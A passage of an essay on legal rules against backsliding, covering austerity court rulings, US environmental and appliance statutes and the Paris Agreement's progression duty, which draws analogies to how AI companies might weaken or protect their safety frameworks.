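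*Latvia* (2009), a cable from the US Embassy in Riga, summarised the ruling as allowing pension cuts in principle but finding that the government had not shown enough deliberation. The law had a fixed end date and required ministers to review the cuts twice a year, so it would have had a good claim to be temporary under the Committee's 2012 letter. The judges ruled against it because the government had not examined alternatives and had held a consultation they considered a formality. The letter no longer lists alternatives or consultation separately.

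### Portugal's austerity budgets

Portugal's Constitutional Court reached more mixed results, on different grounds. *Constitutional Adjudication as a Forum for Contesting Austerity* (Violante, 2021) describes how the conditions of an international rescue programme led the legislature to cut wages, pensions and social benefits. The 2012 budget took away the two extra months of pay that public employees received each year, along with the matching payments to pensioners on more than 1,000 euros a month. These cuts were to last three years.

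In July 2012 the Court ruled that the measure breached the constitutional principle of equality, because it imposed a sacrifice on public employees and pensioners that others did not have to make. But the judges let the cut stand for the rest of that year, so the people affected still lost a year of payments. Expatica's *Portuguese court strikes down rescue pay cuts* reports that the judges did not want to endanger the government's deficit target. The year was half over, and ministers had little time to find the money elsewhere before the lenders checked.

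The government tried a smaller cut in the 2013 budget, suspending only the holiday payment. By then it had also raised taxes on private-sector workers, so it could argue that everyone was contributing. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Court took this into account but considered the suspension together with public employees' earlier pay cuts, and found the combined burden unequal and disproportionate. Adding the cuts together guards against a series of small reductions that the Belgian test might miss.

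In April 2013, Portugal's Constitutional Court struck down four of the nine measures before it, according to *Portugal's unions hail court rejection of pension, wage cuts* (2013), on the activist blog Revolting Europe. The four included cuts to sickness and unemployment benefits. The finance minister, Vítor Gaspar, resigned that July. According to EUI's *Constitutional Change through Euro Crisis Law* (2019), he wrote in his resignation letter that the Court's rulings had undermined his credibility.

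A later budget reduced survivors' pensions for people who already received more than 2,000 euros a month in pensions. Eurofound reports that the Court rejected this cut as well, because the rule ignored all other income. A widow with a pension of 2,100 euros a month could lose money, while another with a small pension and several flats she rented out lost nothing.

The Latvian judges focused on how parliament had reached its decision, and the Portuguese judges on who bore the cuts. A government can sometimes pass an equality test by spreading the same total loss over more people, but the test is still useful because people with little political influence are the easiest targets for cuts.

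### Is the test too vague?

Scholars have criticized the UN test for years. Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis (2014), in *Two steps forward, no steps back?*, describe its criteria as "evolving", and *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* counts ten distinct versions. Governments and their critics can therefore each choose the version that suits them.

The baseline is also hard to measure. In Latvia, the Saeima argued that the judges should consider the 10 per cent pension cut in light of several years of increases. Prices matter too, since pensioners lose only about 7 per cent of their purchasing power if pensions fall by 10 per cent while prices fall by 3 per cent. The Saeima also warned that without the cuts the pension reserves would run out within a couple of years. The cut was a clear loss compared with what pensioners received in June 2009, but it might have been a gain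 compared with an insolvent pension fund in 2011. Rights can also weaken without any cut, for instance if rents rise and housing benefit stays the same. It is unclear whether a government that does nothing to prevent this has taken a "deliberate" step backwards.

Perhaps the most damaging complaint about the doctrine is that the Committee seldom holds states to it. *Unwinding Retrogression* traces the doctrine to a single sentence in the 1990 comment and describes it as rarely used. Courts that enforce a similar rule of their own, such as Belgium's, have done more to stop particular cuts.

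Defenders can reply that a duty to give reasons is valuable even when the test for judging them is loose. Warwick notes the argument that holding governments to their normal standard in a crisis is socially useful because it forces them to explain themselves, and adds that it gives campaigners a standard to hold them to. Farahat's *Combatting TINA-Rhetoric through Judicial Review* (2018) finds that German and Portuguese constitutional judges both require legislators to give reasons for pay cuts during the legislative procedure. It is harder for a government to claim that "there is no alternative" (TINA) once it has to list the alternatives it considered.

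The Latvian case supports this reply. The judges did not need to decide how large a pension should be, because the government's own papers showed that nobody had done the necessary analysis. But the papers mattered because a court read them and could annul the law. The Committee can only criticise, so a government has less reason to take care in justifying its cuts. A duty to give reasons therefore needs an independent reviewer, preferably one who can block or delay the change.

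### A checklist for weakening a commitment

Little in these criteria is peculiar to pensions, and people can use them to judge other commitments, including an AI company's safety framework. The burden of answering falls on whoever wants to weaken the commitment:

- What exactly becomes weaker, and compared with which earlier state?
- What is the reason, and can an outsider check it?
- Which less harmful alternatives did the decision-makers study, and why did they reject them?
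- Did the people who rely on the commitment take part before the decision?
- Does the loss fall unfairly on one group?
- How long will the harm last, and what date or event will bring the old protection back?
- What is the essential minimum, and does the change leave it intact?
- Who reviewed the change independently?

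## American statutes that forbid weaker environmental and energy standards

Several American statutes contain one-way rules, which lawyers call *anti-backsliding* provisions. Like the French principle, they bind officials but leave the legislature free to change the law. The Clean Water Act bars officials from loosening the pollution limits in a discharger's permit. The Safe Drinking Water Act bars them from reducing the level of public health protection, and the federal law on appliances bars them from weakening the energy-efficiency figure in a standard. Only the Clean Water Act provision lists exceptions.

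### The Clean Water Act: listed exceptions above a floor

A factory or sewage plant that pipes wastewater into an American river needs a permit, which limits how much of each pollutant it may release. Permits last up to five years, and at renewal the discharger may ask for looser limits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first restricted such loosening by regulation, and in 1987 Congress wrote the restriction into the Clean Water Act as section 402(o).

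Section 402(o) covers two kinds of limit. The first applies where the EPA has no national guideline for an industry, so the permit writer sets a limit by professional judgement. If the EPA later publishes a looser guideline, the discharger must still keep its tighter limit. The second kind keeps a particular river clean enough to meet its water quality standard. According to EPA guidance, officials may relax these limits only under the conditions in section 303(d)(4) or under one of the exceptions. Those conditions are roughly that a river that fails its standard must still reach it, and that any change on a clean river must follow the state's policy against degrading clean water.

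Under the exceptions, officials may grant a looser limit if:

- the discharger has substantially altered or extended the plant in a way that justifies one;
- new information shows that a looser limit would have been right from the start;
- the EPA finds that it made a technical mistake, or misread the law, when it set a limit by professional judgement;
- events beyond the permit holder's control make a looser limit necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available;
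- the discharger has obtained one of several variances that the Act offers elsewhere;
- the discharger installed the required treatment, ran and maintained it properly, and still could not meet the limit.

Congress specified that revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information, so regulators can't justify a weaker limit by revising their own documents. A plant whose treatment falls short of its limit can get a new one based on what the treatment achieves. If the plant was supposed to reach 10 milligrams per litre and manages 12, its new limit can be 12 but no higher, even if the national guideline allows 30.

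Even when an exception applies, a permit may not be looser than the national guidelines in effect at renewal, and loosening it may not cause a river to violate its water quality standard. Suppose a tannery has a limit of 10, the guideline allows 30, and any discharge above 20 would violate the river's standard. If a disaster beyond the tannery's control makes 10 unattainable, officials may raise the limit to at most 20.

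Section 402(o) protects permits but not the guidelines or water quality standards that set their floor. The EPA can weaken a guideline, and a state can weaken a water quality standard with the EPA's approval. Either change would lower the floor for every permit that depends on it.

An AI company could copy this design fairly directly. The invented company with the six-week outside test could list the events that would justify a shorter test, such as a proven error in its original risk estimate or the closure of the only qualified laboratory. It could then set a one-week minimum that applies in all cases. That minimum would need its own protection, or the company could rewrite it.

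### Safe drinking water and the PFAS dispute

Section 1412(b)(9) of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires the EPA to review each drinking water standard at least every six years. Any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons", so the rule applies to health outcomes.

In April 2024 the EPA limited six PFAS, extremely durable chemicals that manufacturers use to repel water and stains. Since 2025 it has been trying to withdraw the limits on four of them, while keeping those on the two best known, PFOA and PFOS.

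The EPA began in court, where water utilities and chemical manufacturers were already challenging the 2024 rule. In September 2025 it asked the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to strike down the four limits, saying it had used the wrong procedure to set them. Under the Act, the EPA first determines whether to regulate a contaminant and then sets a limit. For these four contaminants it had proposed both steps together, with one round of public comment, and it now says the Act requires two rounds.

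The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and its allies opposed the request. NRDC's *Respondent-Intervenors' Opposition to the Environmental Protection Agency's Motion for Partial Vacatur* (2025) describes "twin one-way ratchets" in the Act. One is the anti-backsliding provision, and the other bars the EPA from withdrawing a final determination to regulate. The D.C. Circuit established the second in *NRDC v. Regan* (2023), a case about the rocket fuel chemical perchlorate. The groups argued that the EPA wanted judges to do what the Act forbids the agency to do.

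On 21 January 2026, three judges denied the EPA's request to drop four limits on PFAS in drinking water. The arguments were "not so clear as to warrant summary action", according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026). In March the court also refused to put the dispute over the four limits on hold, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

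The EPA then tried to withdraw the limits by regulation. The agency's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions* (2026), published in May, relies solely on the procedural error and does not claim that the four chemicals are safer than the agency had thought. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings* (2026), suggests that the EPA may have chosen this framing to strengthen its position against expected lawsuits.

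The EPA argues that section 1412(b)(9) covers only revisions of standards that were lawful to begin with. When a court strikes down an unlawful standard, nobody has to show that public health is as well protected as before, and the EPA argues that the same should apply when the agency itself finds a standard unlawful.

This comparison is flawed because the EPA, unlike a court, is not independent. New leaders who dislike a predecessor's standard have an incentive to find a legal flaw in it. If their own finding is enough to let them weaken the standard, the provision stops only officials who admit that the standard was lawful. The Clean Water Act has an exception for misreading the law, but it is narrow and limits how far requirements can be weakened. Congress put no such exception in section 1412(b)(9), so the EPA has to read one in, and its version has no such limit.

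The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, one of the utility groups challenging the 2024 rule, opposed the EPA's request to put part of the case on hold. It told the court that the anti-backsliding provision made a ruling on the existing rule "all but inevitable" (AMWA 2026).

The EPA also argues that removing the limits would "maintain" protection, because water suppliers don't have to meet any federal limit for these four chemicals until 2029. It therefore compares its proposal with the protection that people have today. The agency relies on *City of Waukesha v. EPA* (2003), in which the D.C. Circuit referred to the protection that a limit "actually provides". But that case involved a radium limit that had been in force for decades, so the judges didn't have to decide how to assess protection before a compliance deadline.

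If the EPA is right, every new standard is unprotected in the years between publication and compliance, when water suppliers would save the most money from its repeal. The Belgian judges in the Brussels car case instead counted a scheduled improvement as part of the baseline.

The proposal's economic analysis, unlike its legal argument, uses the 2024 rule as its baseline. The EPA estimates that rescission would save $11.6 million a year and forgo $6.7 million in benefits, mostly because of worse health. These figures cover only one of the four chemicals because the agency has too little data on the others (Vargas 2026, *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*). An economic analysis may properly use a different baseline from a legal test, but the EPA will find it awkward to argue that it has maintained protection when it expects worse health.

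The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the 2024 rule on 18 September 2026 and had not ruled by early October. National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* reports that the judges repeatedly asked how the single round of comments had harmed the challengers, who had been able to comment. They also asked whether the EPA can ever reverse a determination to regulate. According to the article, the limits on PFOA and PFOS will probably survive, but the outcome for the other four is less certain. If the court strikes those four down, the anti-backsliding provision won't preserve them, because a one-way rule can't protect a commitment that was invalidly adopted.

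### Appliance standards and the moment they lock

The appliance rule is the easiest of the three to apply. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the Secretary of Energy may not prescribe an amended standard that raises a product's maximum allowable energy use or lowers its minimum required efficiency. Anyone can check a revision by comparing the new number with the old one, provided they agree on which old number is the baseline.

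*NRDC v. Abraham*, decided in 2004 by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, concerned an efficiency standard for central air conditioners. The Clinton administration had completed the standard, and the Federal Register published it on 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. It raised the minimum efficiency from 10 to 13, measured by cooling delivered per unit of electricity, and gave manufacturers until 2006 to comply. The Bush administration postponed the rule's effective date and then, in 2002, set the minimum at 12 instead.

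The Energy Department argued that the standard of 13 had never taken effect, so the baseline was still 10 and 12 was an improvement. The judges held that the department could not weaken a standard once it had published it as a final rule, whatever the effective date or compliance deadline. Otherwise, the department could have evaded the statute by postponing a standard until it had written a weaker one. The ruling restored the standard of 13, which applied from 2006.

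The EPA's baseline argument about PFAS is close to the one the Energy Department lost in the Second Circuit. The D.C. Circuit doesn't have to follow that decision, though, and the two statutes are worded differently. "Protection of the health of persons" leaves more room to argue about present conditions than a minimum efficiency figure does.

In May 2025 the Energy Department announced 47 deregulatory actions, many of them proposals to undo efficiency standards. For some products, including air cleaners and portable air conditioners, it proposed to remove the federal standard. For others it proposed to return to older levels Congress had set in the statute.

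The wording of the law offers some defence for a complete repeal, because it forbids a weaker "amended standard" and a repeal leaves no standard. But that reading would let the department remove the limit on an appliance's electricity use while forbidding it to raise the limit by 1 per cent. A return to an older level is harder to defend, because it would replace the current number with a weaker one, as the department tried to do in 2002.

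Congress can remove standards more simply. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets it cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority in each house, with the president's signature. In May 2025 it cancelled standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators, all of which the Department of Energy had completed in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The anti-backsliding rule did not prevent this. The Act also bars the department from issuing substantially the same rule again unless Congress authorises it, so the cancellation works as a one-way rule against the standards.

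### Whether listed exceptions keep a rule workable

Experience under the three statutes suggests that officials look for flexibility whether or not Congress provides it. Under the appliance law, they have sometimes found it by changing definitions. Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons of water a minute in 1992, and the Energy Department later applied that limit to all the nozzles on a fixture combined. In 2020 it decided to apply the limit to each nozzle separately, which let a fixture with three nozzles use three times as much water without any change to the official limit. The next administration reversed this decision, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered the reversal undone.

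Using a listed exception would have been more honest, because the department would have had to name its reason for allowing more water use and show that it applied. But an exception might not have helped the department. The Clean Water Act's exceptions deal with hardship and error, including new information and events beyond anyone's control. None of them would cover a preference for stronger showers, and new administrations often want a change simply because they prefer a different policy.

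When a standard causes hardship, relief for individual companies can achieve much of what weakening the standard would. The Energy Department can exempt a manufacturer from an appliance standard under a separate statute. In 2012 it gave several lamp makers two years' relief from a fluorescent-lamp standard after Chinese export restrictions made essential rare-earth materials scarce and expensive. The standard itself didn't change, so no weaker rule had to be repealed when the relief ended.

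The Clean Water Act's list of exceptions seems useful mainly because it lets a discharger whose equipment fails despite proper care get a weaker limit without challenging the whole rule, but doesn't extend this to one that merely finds the limit expensive. The exceptions may still be applied badly, because deciding whether a company ran its equipment "properly" takes technical judgement, and the company knows more about its equipment than the official who reviews the request.

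### Whether a lock at publication slows agencies down

Officials who can't loosen a standard after publishing it have a reason to wait until they are sure of it. The drinking water record appears to support this. In the 27 years before the 2024 rule, EPA issued only three determinations to regulate, for perchlorate in 2011 and for PFOA and PFOS in 2021, according to its *Respondents' Combined Reply in Support of Their Motion for Partial Vacatur* (2025).

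But when Congress added the anti-backsliding provision in 1996, it also dropped a duty to regulate 25 more contaminants every three years and told the EPA to weigh costs against benefits. Either change could explain much of the slowdown. Vargas expects the EPA's new reading of the Act to slow future standards further, but attributes this to the extra round of comments and a second opportunity to sue.

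The appliance programme offers better evidence. After *Abraham*, the department could not loosen a published standard even to correct a miscalculation. In 2016 it therefore created a short period before publication in which outsiders could report errors. That December it completed four standards, including one for portable air conditioners, and posted them for this review. The administration changed in January, and the new officials never sent the standards for publication. NRDC and others sued, and in 2019 the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ordered the department to publish them in *NRDC v. Perry*. The ban on loosening published standards was probably one reason for the delay of about three years, since the officials could not have weakened these four after publishing them.

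The ban on weakening standards also gives officials who support a standard a reason to hurry. If they publish it before leaving office, their successors can't easily weaken it, which helps explain why final rules appear around inaugurations. But rushing can also make a rule easier to remove. The EPA combined its two steps for the four PFAS partly because it thought Congress wanted faster action, and that shortcut is now the main legal ground for removing the limits.

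Judges could end the delay in *Perry* because the department's own regulation required it to publish a standard once the error review ended. An AI company that has drafted a stronger safety framework normally has no such duty. If the bar on weakening its commitments applies only from publication, the company can withhold the draft indefinitely, unless a law or an earlier promise sets a date for the next version.

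## The Paris Agreement's duty of progression and its record

The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets such dates for governments. Each party has to submit a climate pledge every five years, and the treaty says each pledge will go further than the one before. There have been three rounds of pledges, in 2015–16, around 2020 and in 2025–26, which gives outsiders two chances to compare new pledges with old ones.

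The treaty calls a pledge a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC). Each government chooses its own target, and the other parties can't amend or reject it. A country may promise a percentage cut from a past year's emissions or a cut from a forecast of what its emissions would otherwise be. Many poorer countries make part of their pledge conditional on foreign money.

Between rounds, the parties carry out a *global stocktake*, a review of how far the world as a whole is from the treaty's goals. The goals are to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and the next is due in 2028. Each party has to take the results into account in its next pledge, although the parties don't assess countries individually in the stocktake.

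### The wording of articles 4(3) and 4(11)

Under article 4(3) of the *Paris Agreement*, each new pledge "will represent a progression beyond the Party's then current nationally determined contribution" and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities and capabilities.

The progression clause compares a country's pledge only with its previous pledge, not with what the country did in the meantime. A country that missed its last target can satisfy the clause by announcing a bigger one, and a very low pledge is easy to exceed the next time. The ambition clause should prevent very low pledges, but it is much harder to apply because someone has to judge how much a country could have done.

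The treaty doesn't say how to measure progression either. Suppose a country promised to cut its emissions from 100 million tonnes in 2020 to 70 million in 2030, or 3 million a year, and now promises 65 million by 2035. It can claim progression because the new target is lower, even though it has to cut only 1 million tonnes a year after 2030, a third of the earlier pace. Because each round usually sets a target for a later year, a country whose emissions are falling anyway can nearly always offer a lower number.

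Article 4(11) lets a party adjust its existing pledge at any time between rounds "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". On one reading, this rules out weaker pledges, since the phrase would otherwise add nothing. Susan Biniaz, who had been the US State Department's lead climate lawyer at the Paris talks, disagreed. She read the article as encouraging stronger pledges without prohibiting weaker ones, and said negotiators could have written an express ban if they had wanted one.

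If Biniaz is right, article 4(3) has a large loophole. A party could lower its pledge in the fourth year of a cycle and then meet the duty of progression in the fifth by improving on the lower figure.

### Whether "will" creates a legal duty

The negotiators chose the verbs in article 4 carefully. Under article 4(2), each party "shall" prepare and communicate pledges, the usual wording for a treaty obligation. Article 4(3) uses neither "shall" nor "should". On the last day of the Paris conference, the American delegation insisted on changing a "shall" to a "should" in article 4(4), because it wanted to avoid a binding emissions target that might need the Senate's consent.

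Many lawyers therefore read "will" as only a strong expectation. The climate law specialist Lavanya Rajamani took roughly this view of article 4(3), although in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016) she also found "binding obligations of conduct" on cutting emissions elsewhere in the treaty. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make a proper effort, while an obligation of result requires it to succeed. Christina Voigt argued from 2016 onwards that article 4(3) sets a standard of conduct that parties must meet when writing their pledges.

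The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, addressed the question in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* of 23 July 2025. The United States and Kuwait had argued that nobody can review the content of a pledge, according to Just Security. The judges unanimously rejected that position.

Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ and the UN Climate Regime* (2025) explains that the Court read "will" in article 4(3) as prescriptive, so a party's pledges "must become more demanding over time". Besides submitting a pledge every five years, each party must do its utmost to make it reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and the pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. How much is enough depends on a country's past emissions, wealth and technical capacity. A state that breaches the duty commits an internationally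 wrongful act, for which other states can hold it responsible.

However, a party doesn't break the law merely by missing its target. It must make its best efforts, using measures that could reasonably be expected to work.

The opinion is not binding, though *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* describes it as an authoritative statement of the law. It also doesn't settle how to measure progression, because the Court declined to prescribe "precisely what constitutes a progression". The country that slowed its cuts from 3 million tonnes a year to 1 million could still argue that 65 million is lower than 70 million. Calling that pledge "more demanding" seems wrong to me, but the Court did not say so.

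The ruling may also make governments more careful about what they sign. The Court concluded that 1.5°C is the primary goal by treating later decisions by the parties as agreements on how to interpret the treaty, even though those decisions were not binding when the parties adopted them. Völkerrechtsblog warns that this could make consensus harder to reach in future talks. An AI company whose lawyers see a court interpret "will" as a duty ten years after it was written has a similar reason to use "may" in its next safety framework.

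### Brazil's unchanged 43 per cent

In its first pledge, Brazil said it would cut its emissions to 43 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. In December 2020 it submitted an update with the same percentage and base year. But in the meantime Brazil had raised its estimate of its 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to about 2.8 billion.

A 43 per cent cut leaves 57 per cent of the starting amount. Under the old estimate of that amount, Brazil could emit 0.57 × 2.1, or about 1.2 billion tonnes, in 2030. Under the new one, it could emit 0.57 × 2.8, or about 1.6 billion. Brazil had allowed itself another 400 million tonnes in 2030 without changing the 43 per cent target. To stay at 1.2 billion, it would have needed to promise a cut of about 57 per cent.

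| Pledge | Cut by 2030 | Estimate of 2005 emissions (billion tonnes) | Resulting 2030 level (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 43% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 43% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2022 | 50% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 53% | 2.56 | 1.2 |

Governments have good reasons to correct their emissions records, and a correction doesn't always weaken a pledge. If the old method had missed a quarter of Brazil's emissions in every year, 1.2 billion tonnes on the old method would equal 1.6 billion on the new one, and the pledge would require the same work as before. But if the correction raised the 2005 figure by a larger percentage than the figures for recent years, part of the increase in allowed emissions does weaken the pledge. This probably happened in Brazil, where deforestation caused much of the 2005 total and had fallen steeply since.

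In 2021, six young activists sued the Brazilian government over its 2020 pledge. As the table shows, Brazil did not return to the level it had first promised until 2023, under a new president. Its percentage target had risen from 43 to 53 per cent, but its target in tonnes was the same as seven years earlier. Its 2035 pledge states the target both as a percentage and in tonnes, so a later revision of the 2005 figure would be easy to spot.

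An AI developer could weaken a promise by the same arithmetic. Suppose it promises to halve the number of successful attacks on its safeguards from the 100 recorded in tests of its 2025 model. It then retests that model with a tougher method and records 200, so its target rises from 50 to 100. If it tests its new model only with the easier method, it can report success without any improvement. An outsider would need both models' results on the same test to notice.

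### Mexico's pledge in court

Mexico also updated its pledge in December 2020. It kept its target of holding 2030 emissions 22 per cent below the level they would otherwise reach, but it raised its forecast of that level from 973 million tonnes to 991 million. Its permitted emissions therefore rose from about 759 million tonnes to 773 million. It also dropped an earlier promise that emissions would peak in 2026.

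A forecast baseline is even easier to change than one based on a past year. Mexico's officials only had to predict faster growth, whereas Brazil's had to estimate past emissions.

Greenpeace Mexico challenged the update under the Mexican constitution, which protects the right to a healthy environment and requires the state to realise rights progressively. In 2021 a federal court suspended the new pledge while the case continued, which left the old one in force. The dispute became largely moot in November 2022, when Mexico's next pledge raised its 22 per cent target to 35 per cent.

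The extra 14 million tonnes was less than 2 per cent of Mexico's permitted emissions, so a Belgian judge might not have called the reduction significant. The Mexican judges could act on it because they had the power to suspend a government decision. The Paris Agreement has only a committee of experts, which it requires to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

### What the 2035 pledges add up to

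Pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2025). By the end of September, the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) had 64 new pledges covering about 30 per cent of global emissions, according to its *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025). Many governments submitted theirs just before COP30, that November's climate summit in Brazil, and the UN Development Programme counted 128 parties with new pledges by the end of the year. A negotiating text from the next summit, the COP31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), puts the number at 163 out of about 194 on 9 November 2026.

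If countries carry out these pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 6 per cent below their 2019 level, or 9 per cent if they also meet the conditional parts. These figures come from the secretariat's 2026 synthesis report, as reported in Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026). Scientists estimate that emissions must fall by about 60 per cent to limit warming to 1.5°C and 37 per cent to stay below 2°C, according to CNA's *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026).

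The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a separate estimate each year in its Emissions Gap Report. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the October 2026 edition's estimates of warming by 2100: 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries fully meet their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also reach their net-zero targets. The secretariat's range for pledges and long-term targets together is 1.7 to 2.3°C.

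A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had projected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries fully implemented their pledges. The outlook got worse even though dozens more countries had submitted pledges. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, said this was because the United States had left the Agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards.

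UNEP also changed its baseline in 2026. It used to measure the gap between pledges and a path that barely exceeded 1.5°C, but it now considers that path impossible and uses one on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. According to the summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes on the new measure and would have been 25 billion on the old one. UNEP published both figures, so readers can see that the new baseline reduces the reported gap by 9 billion tonnes.

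None of this shows directly whether the new pledges are stronger than the previous ones. The International Energy Agency (IEA) compared the yearly change in energy-related carbon dioxide emissions that each round implied. The first pledges implied growth of 0.6 per cent a year, and the second round, around the Glasgow summit of 2021, implied cuts of about 1 per cent a year until 2030. In *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*, the IEA finds that the latest round implies growth of 0.4 per cent a year to 2035, or a decline of 0.3 per cent a year if the conditional parts of the pledges are included.

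Measured by pace, the parties as a group moved forward once and then backward. Some of the reversal comes from the IEA leaving out the United States' pledges after the country withdrew. Article 4(3) applies to each party separately, so the group total can't show that any particular country broke the rule. All 194 parties could comply by pledging slightly lower emissions for a later year while their combined pace slowed.

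Governments have made little use of article 4(11) to strengthen their pledges. By September 2025, only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets in this round, Carbon Brief reports. COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026 without adopting a text that would have asked parties to revisit and strengthen their pledges before the 2028 stocktake. This was mainly because of a dispute over fossil fuels (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). Separate talks on cutting emissions also ended without a decision. Article 4(3) remains in force, but the parties have not collectively asked anyone to do more before the next round.

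### Submitting late

A government can avoid making a stronger pledge by not submitting a new one. Its old pledge stays in place, and there is no new document to call a regression. The ICJ treats submitting a pledge every five years as an obligation of result, so a state that fails to submit is in breach, but the treaty sets no penalty. In February 2025, 95 per cent of countries were late, so each government had little reason to feel singled out.

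The delay also weakened the review. Parties are supposed to submit their pledges 9 to 12 months before the relevant summit, according to UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers*, so that the secretariat can add them up and others can study them. In October 2025 the secretariat had so few that it declined to draw global conclusions. More than 50 parties that UNDP had expected to submit at COP30 postponed until 2026, for political and operational reasons. Some of them probably lacked staff or data rather than the will to promise more, but observers can't tell which from a missing pledge alone.

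In the *Perry* case, a judge ordered American officials to publish finished efficiency standards they had held back. No court has comparable power over a government that submits its climate pledge a year late.

### Leaving the Agreement

A party can give notice of withdrawal any time from three years after the treaty takes effect for it, and it leaves a year after giving notice. The United States left in November 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in February 2021 under President Biden, and left again in January 2026 after Trump returned to office. The second exit cancelled its pledges of April 2021 and December 2024. The December 2024 pledge was to cut emissions to 61 to 66 per cent below 2005 levels by 2035.

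Under a strict progression duty, a government may not lawfully reduce its pledge from 60 per cent to 50, but it may leave the agreement and promise nothing. In 2017, some officials in the first Trump administration wanted to stay in with a weaker pledge, while others read article 4(11) as forbidding one, which gave them another argument for leaving. The clause should not be blamed for the withdrawal, since Trump had campaigned against the whole agreement, but the flexible reading would have kept a compromise available.

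UNEP estimated in 2025 that the American withdrawal would cancel about 0.1°C of the progress it had reported. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes that year, far more than any other country's, as power plants burned more coal and demand for electricity grew.

The withdrawal also makes compliance look better. In UNEP's 2026 report, the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies will achieve appeared to narrow. Mail & Guardian reports that this was largely because UNEP replaced the American pledge with a projection of current American policy, and that there had otherwise been little progress. When the party furthest from its promise leaves, the average among the remaining parties improves. The same would happen in a review of AI frameworks that counted only the companies still publishing one.

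### How much the progression rule explains

Before the Paris Agreement, global emissions were projected to rise by 20 to 48 per cent by 2035, according to GreentechLead's *UNFCCC report shows global emissions could fall 12% by 2035*. Current pledges imply a small fall instead. The unadopted COP31 text cites the drop in projected warming, from more than 4°C on some earlier projections to around 2.6°C now, as a sign that the Agreement is working. UNEP also credits the Agreement with a key role in lowering projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

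A before-and-after comparison can't separate the Agreement's effects from those of everything else that happened in those years. According to UNEP's 2026 summary, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than predicted. Governments would have installed some solar panels without a treaty once the panels were cheap. The Agreement may have helped to make them cheap by persuading investors that demand would last, but that would be an effect of the whole treaty, including its temperature goals and finance, and not specifically of the progression clause.

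The IEA's figures allow a slightly better test. Pledges became much stronger in the second round but no stronger in aggregate in the third. The same progression clause applied in both rounds, so it can't explain the difference. Domestic politics explains part of it, since a new American president doubled the country's ambition before Glasgow and his successor abandoned the pledge.

The clause may still have kept pledges from weakening further. Brazil and Mexico offer some evidence for this. In 2020 both governments kept their headline percentages but raised the baseline emissions those percentages were measured against, which suggests that they didn't want to publicly announce a smaller number. Both later submitted stronger pledges after criticism and lawsuits that relied on the idea of progression. But these are only two cases, and in each a change in politics or a domestic court may have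 mattered more than the treaty.

The new pledges are also broader. In the secretariat's 2025 sample, 89 per cent of parties had targets covering their whole economy, up from 81 per cent in their previous pledges. The five-year cycle probably contributed, because it makes each government revisit its pledge and explain what has changed. It is harder to tell from this record whether the clause also led governments to start with lower pledges. Researchers have tested this mainly with theory and laboratory experiments on pledging.

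Falling costs have made the duty easier to meet. Solar power, for example, was far cheaper in 2025 than in 2015, so it was easier for a government to promise more of it. AI developers might not have that advantage. If more capable models are harder to secure and test, keeping the same level of safety could cost more each year, and improving on it would cost even more.

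## Trade agreement clauses against lowering labour and environmental protection

Trade agreements treat weak labour and environmental rules as unfair competition. Suppose two countries export shirts, and each values its factory-safety rules at $6 million a year. If one repeals its rules, its factories can undercut the other country's and take orders worth $10 million from them. The first country gains $4 million overall and the second loses $10 million. The second can win the orders back by repealing its own rules, which reduces its loss to $6 million. In this *race to the bottom*, both countries end up with the same orders as at the start and are each $6 million worse off.

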